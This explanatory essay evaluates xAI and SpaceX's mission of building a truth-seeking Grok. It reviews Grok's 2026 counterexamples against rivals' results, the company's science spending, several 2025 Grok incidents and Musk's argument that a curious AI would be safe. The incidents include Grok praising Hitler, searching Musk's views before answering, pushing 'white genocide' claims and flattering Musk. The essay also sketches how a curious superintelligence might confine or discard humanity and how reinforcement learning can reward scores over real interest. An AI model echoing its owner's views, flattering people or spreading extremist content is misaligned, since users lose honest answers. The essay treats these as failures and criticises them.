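Grok 4.5 produced two counterexamples in July. One disproved Graffiti Conjecture 284, a computer-generated statement about networks of points and lines that was about 30 years old. An AI agent called Capy, running on Grok 4.5, found the counterexample in less than ten minutes during a Slack discussion, according to Kalak in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture*. The counterexample was the Hoffman–Singleton graph, a well-known network of 50 points with seven connections each. Anyone can check it with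 a short calculation, but Grok only had to try a known graph rather than construct a new one.

The other counterexample concerned a rule for how strongly a standard smoothing operation evens out a function on a sphere. Mathematicians knew that the rule held in up to three dimensions and failed by 13 dimensions. Grok showed that it fails in four. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Cracks 30-Year-Old Graph Theory Conjecture, Musk Says* (2026) mixes up this result with the Graffiti one, but it also reports that a mathematician who had worked on the problem confirmed the example.

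These discoveries are real, but none is about the physical universe, and they are minor compared with what Grok's rivals achieved in the same year.

### What rivals achieved in 2026

On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems.

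OpenAI then published papers on 372 open problems in a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were important enough for a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

The Brief (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind's system had solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The model proposed proofs, and a separate program checked every step. On November 20, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) called the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

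Researchers have also used rivals' models in physics. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, used about 400 million tokens of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a paper on quantum gravity, AIAIAI.FYI reported. The paper is theoretical and includes no experimental test, but its subject is much closer to "the true nature of the universe" than that of any Grok result above.

A shortage of data centers does not explain the gap. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost at most about $4 million. SpaceX's AI segment spent that much on capital assets every half hour in the third quarter.

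That estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, which was certainly far higher. Large data centers can still matter for science because they make better models possible. But once a developer has a good enough model, trying it on thousands of open problems is cheap. If SpaceX has not matched OpenAI's effort, it is probably because Grok is not good enough or because SpaceX has other priorities.

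More proofs do not automatically bring more understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas once they understood them. He wanted human understanding to stay at the center of the work. SpaceX describes Musk's mission as enabling humanity to understand the universe, and a correct proof that nobody can follow only partly serves that mission.

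SpaceX may have contributed more to the year's discoveries by renting out machines than by developing Grok. There is no public evidence that Alpöge's work ran on the GPUs Anthropic rents, but serving customers from Memphis frees Anthropic's other machines for research. If the goal is for humanity to understand the universe, it does not matter whose model makes the discovery, so the rentals serve the mission even when they help Grok's competitors.

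### Money and staff for science

OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. xAI announced no comparable program when it promised in January to pay for research.

SpaceX does not separate science from the rest of the AI segment's research expense, so investors cannot see how much it spends on scientific research with Grok. By comparison, it told them that it spent $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025.

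Musk's guess about how much computing will go to training Grok does not include a separate share for science. The SpaceX engineering data he plans to use for Grok 5 is unlikely to answer basic questions in physics.

SpaceX's estimate of its potential market shows where it expects to make money. It valued the AI market at $26.5 trillion, according to *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Business applications make up $22.7 trillion of that, or 86%. AI infrastructure accounts for $2.4 trillion, consumer subscriptions for $760 billion and digital advertising for $600 billion. Science has no category of its own, although drug companies and laboratories could be among the business customers.

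Investors have no way to check how much of the Series E, if any, went to the research that xAI promised. SpaceX may still spend money on science, and scientists can use a general model without a special program, as Ivanisvili and Xie did.

### How well Grok seeks the truth

SpaceX defines truth-seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. Its stated goal is to explain what the universe appears to be doing as accurately as current knowledge allows. A very good encyclopedia could meet that goal without discovering anything. SpaceX also promises, elsewhere in the prospectus, an AI that advances scientific discovery, which is much harder.

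SpaceX also argues that live posts from X make Grok more truthful by giving it current information and a range of viewpoints. That is plausible for breaking news, but popular posts are a poor guide to the truth on most other questions. SpaceX acknowledges that the daily posts it counts may include some written by AI.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok vulnerable to extremist views in users' posts. Those posts, which SpaceX presents as an advantage for Grok, were therefore part of the problem.

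Grok 4 had a different fault the same month. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. xAI said the model had tried to match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions. Consulting Musk's opinion directly contradicts SpaceX's definition, since his opinion is not evidence about the conflict.

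Two other episodes involved Musk or subjects he often discusses. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. In November, Grok praised Musk extravagantly, at one point calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated Grok.

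xAI responded to these problems, and publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for some kinds of bias. But the company usually acted after users had complained in public, and Grok's instructions are only one influence on its answers. Training matters too, and is much harder for outsiders to inspect.

Striking failures are also weak evidence of how often a model is wrong. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for the source. Together the tools answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly, and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. That was a poor result for a model that xAI promoted as truth-seeking, but finding an article's source is a narrow task. Grok 3 is also several generations old, so the test can't show how accurate Grok 4.7 is.

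### Musk's safety argument

Musk also chose the mission for safety reasons. He believed that an AI far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity, Information Age reported when xAI launched. xAI would make its AI "maximally curious" instead of programming moral rules into it. Such an AI would want to understand the universe, and Musk expected it to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than anything else, according to BTW Media. He called this approach "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety, Silicon UK reported.

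The main weakness is that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Biologists find mice and fruit flies fascinating, but they breed them in captivity, experiment on them and kill them. A curious AI might keep a small number of people for study, or decide that it had learned enough about them. It might also find something more interesting to do with the Earth's energy and materials.

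A defender could answer that captivity would ruin people as a subject of study. A free civilization keeps producing new art, science and behavior that no sample could reproduce, and destroying it would lose that information forever. This gives a curious AI a reason to be careful, at least while it still has much to learn. But the argument makes people's safety depend on how surprising they remain, and it gives the AI no reason to prevent suffering that it finds interesting.

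Even if the argument were sound, xAI would still have to make an AI curious in the right way. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get high scores without developing a lasting interest in the world. Musk's argument depends on curiosity, but SpaceX's definition of truth-seeking does not mention it, and an AI could report facts accurately without caring whether humanity survives.

### A research program, a design principle or a message

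The mission, read as a research program, fits the founding team's experience in mathematics and science but fits the company's later behavior less well. xAI and SpaceX have published detailed claims about chips, buildings and users, but no comparable account of scientific work. Most of the founding researchers have also left.

The mission makes more sense as a principle for designing models. It explains why SpaceX defines truth-seeking so carefully and cites a science test as evidence of Grok's ability. It also gives the company a reason to treat an answer based on Musk's opinion as a fault to correct. The failures of 2025 show that the principle was not enough to control what Grok wrote, but they don't refute this reading, since companies often fall short of their principles.

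If the mission is meant as a message to recruits and investors, that would explain where it appears. In January, xAI followed the sentence about understanding the universe with an appeal for "mission-oriented individuals" to join its team. SpaceX put the aim near the start of its prospectus, ahead of its financial results. A grand purpose can attract researchers who have well-paid offers elsewhere, and it can make years of losses easier for shareholders to accept.

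Marketing does not fully explain the mission, though. Musk linked it to AI safety in 2023, before xAI had a product or a large data center to finance, and he may well believe in it. But the spending follows the commercial plan much more closely than any published scientific one. SpaceX would need most of the same chips, buildings and turbines if its only aim were to sell AI services.
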